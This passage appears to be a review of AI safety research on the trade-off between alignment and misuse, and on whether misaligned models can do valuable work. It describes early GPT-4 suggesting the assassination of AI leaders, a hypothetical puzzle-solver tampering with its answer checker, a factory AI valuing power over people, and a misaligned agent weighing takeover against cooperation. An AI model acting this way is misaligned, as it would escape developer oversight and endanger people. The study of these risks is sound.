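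Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this helps counter misuse, but they argue that a model without much training in helpfulness would be less dangerous to begin with. They add that refusal training doesn't stop the developer, or a government that controls the developer, from misusing the system. A highly capable agent that wanted to resist misuse might succeed, but customers and developers may not want an assistant that resists them.

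An early version of GPT-4 shows why it matters whose wishes a model follows. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. Guest and colleagues recount that when a tester played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field. By one definition the model was well aligned, since it tried to satisfy its user. Guest and colleagues define alignment by the developer's intentions instead, so they think training a model to refuse such requests improves its alignment. Their definition covers misuse by customers but not the problem of a malicious developer, which they call the bad principal problem.

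Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research is a good candidate for escaping the trade-off. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or manipulative inputs, and doesn't give anyone a new way to choose that behaviour. However, they note that a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its original goals were bad. They also see promise in control methods, especially if they use information about who is using a system and how.

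Some researchers emphasize governance because many policies could reduce both risks. Slowing a race between developers gives everyone more time for precautions. Mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, clearer liability for harm, and identity checks on customers might also help with both. Publishing a powerful model's parameters is harder to judge. It makes misuse easier and gives the developer less control over how people deploy the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

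More controversially, they propose research on preventing a takeover without developing techniques for fine-grained control of a model's behaviour. This approach would probably make models less useful, since customers want that control. Companies would have little commercial reason to pursue this research, so it is the kind of neglected work that Guest and colleagues want public institutions to fund.

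Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their analysis speculative and examine only a few techniques. They also say that a rise in misuse risk wouldn't alone justify abandoning alignment. Suppose a method lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. The total of the two risks falls from 12% to 9%, so the method is worthwhile. If access rules then halve the chance of misuse, the total falls to 6.5%. In this case the trade-off is a reason to combine alignment with access restrictions, but it doesn't make misuse the higher priority.

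### Can a misaligned model do hard, useful work?

Some researchers doubt that better elicitation can safely produce the most valuable work while models remain misaligned. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) makes this argument about AI systems capable of projects on the scale of curing cancer. Barnett and Gillen both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

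Barnett and Gillen argue that nobody can list the necessary steps of such projects in advance, so people have to specify the result they want and let the system find a way to reach it. The system will meet many unfamiliar obstacles, and nobody can train it on a ready-made answer to each, so it must be able to work out new plans that still lead to the result. They conclude that it will behave approximately as a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their outcomes.

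They express a purely consequentialist goal as

I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

Here *a* stands for the system's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, *g* for whether the goal was achieved, and ε for a small number. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Once the later state is known, the early actions reveal almost nothing more about whether the system achieved its goal. Checkmate is such a goal in chess, whereas a rule about legal moves is a constraint on the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen expect real systems to combine goals and constraints but think the goals will drive most of the problem-solving.

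The system must also learn facts and skills that nobody had when it was trained. If people decide what it learns, they have to understand the research well enough to direct it, and progress slows towards human speed. If the system decides for itself, it may change in ways its developers didn't foresee.

Developers reward what a system does during training, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one of Barnett and Gillen's examples, a developer trains a system to solve puzzles and penalises it for tampering with the program that checks the answers. The system might learn not to want to tamper, or it might learn the false belief that tampering doesn't work. Both make it behave well in training, but the false belief protects the developer only until the system discovers that tampering works. In another example, a system that runs a factory gains influence over employees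 because this helps the factory, and ends up partly valuing power over people for its own sake.

Finally, Barnett and Gillen argue that a misaligned system of this kind would have little reason to help with research that doesn't serve its own goals. Developers could train it on similar research, but that works best when answers are easy to check and people have already produced many good examples. It is also unclear whether the training would carry over to research nobody has done before. They therefore expect plans to automate alignment research to be either very dangerous or not useful enough to finish the research in time.

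They concede that AI systems can easily be both useful and safe on simpler tasks, such as writing fairly simple code. They don't claim that a safe and powerful system is impossible, only that it is unlikely with current methods, and they acknowledge that their argument may contain mistakes that would dramatically change its conclusions. If people could fully understand what a system was thinking, for instance, much of the difficulty would disappear.

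Each step of the argument can be challenged. On the claim about training, Greenblatt now thinks that current training gives more predictable results than he expected, and that the behaviour models learn is narrower and more specific to its context. People at AI companies tell him that everyday misalignment usually has mundane causes. This is evidence against the idea that training leaves goals almost entirely open, but he finds it hard to reconcile with the behaviour of some OpenAI models. Also, none of these models has carried out a research project lasting years.

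A misaligned goal also does not necessarily make a takeover worthwhile. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that extreme power may be no better than moderate power for achieving most goals, and that seeking it has drawbacks. This seems plausible for a limited goal such as having fun tonight. They answer that a takeover might be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Another objection is that a trained system might follow a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They reply that such a system could probably still plan, so it could recognise that power is useful.

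Carlsmith's account of an agent's options suggests a different reply. A misaligned agent can still do good work if that work is its most attractive option, perhaps because a takeover would probably fail or because the developer offers it something it wants. Barnett and Gillen would answer that such incentives have to hold through years of work and in situations nobody predicted, where the agent may find better options. This problem is serious for a long, open-ended project but much smaller for a three-day experiment that people can check before they assign the next one.

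Much therefore depends on how large a speed-up safety research needs. Barnett and Gillen have in mind systems that make it 30 times as fast. Agents would then have to do about 97% of the work, including most of the hard judgments, even if they worked instantly. For a fivefold speed-up, they would have to do only 80%, which could be the part that people find easiest to check. The automated experiments on known faults suggest that agents can already do some of that work well. Whether a fivefold speed-up would be enough depends on how soon somebody builds the more dangerous systems and how much of the remaining 20% people can do by then.
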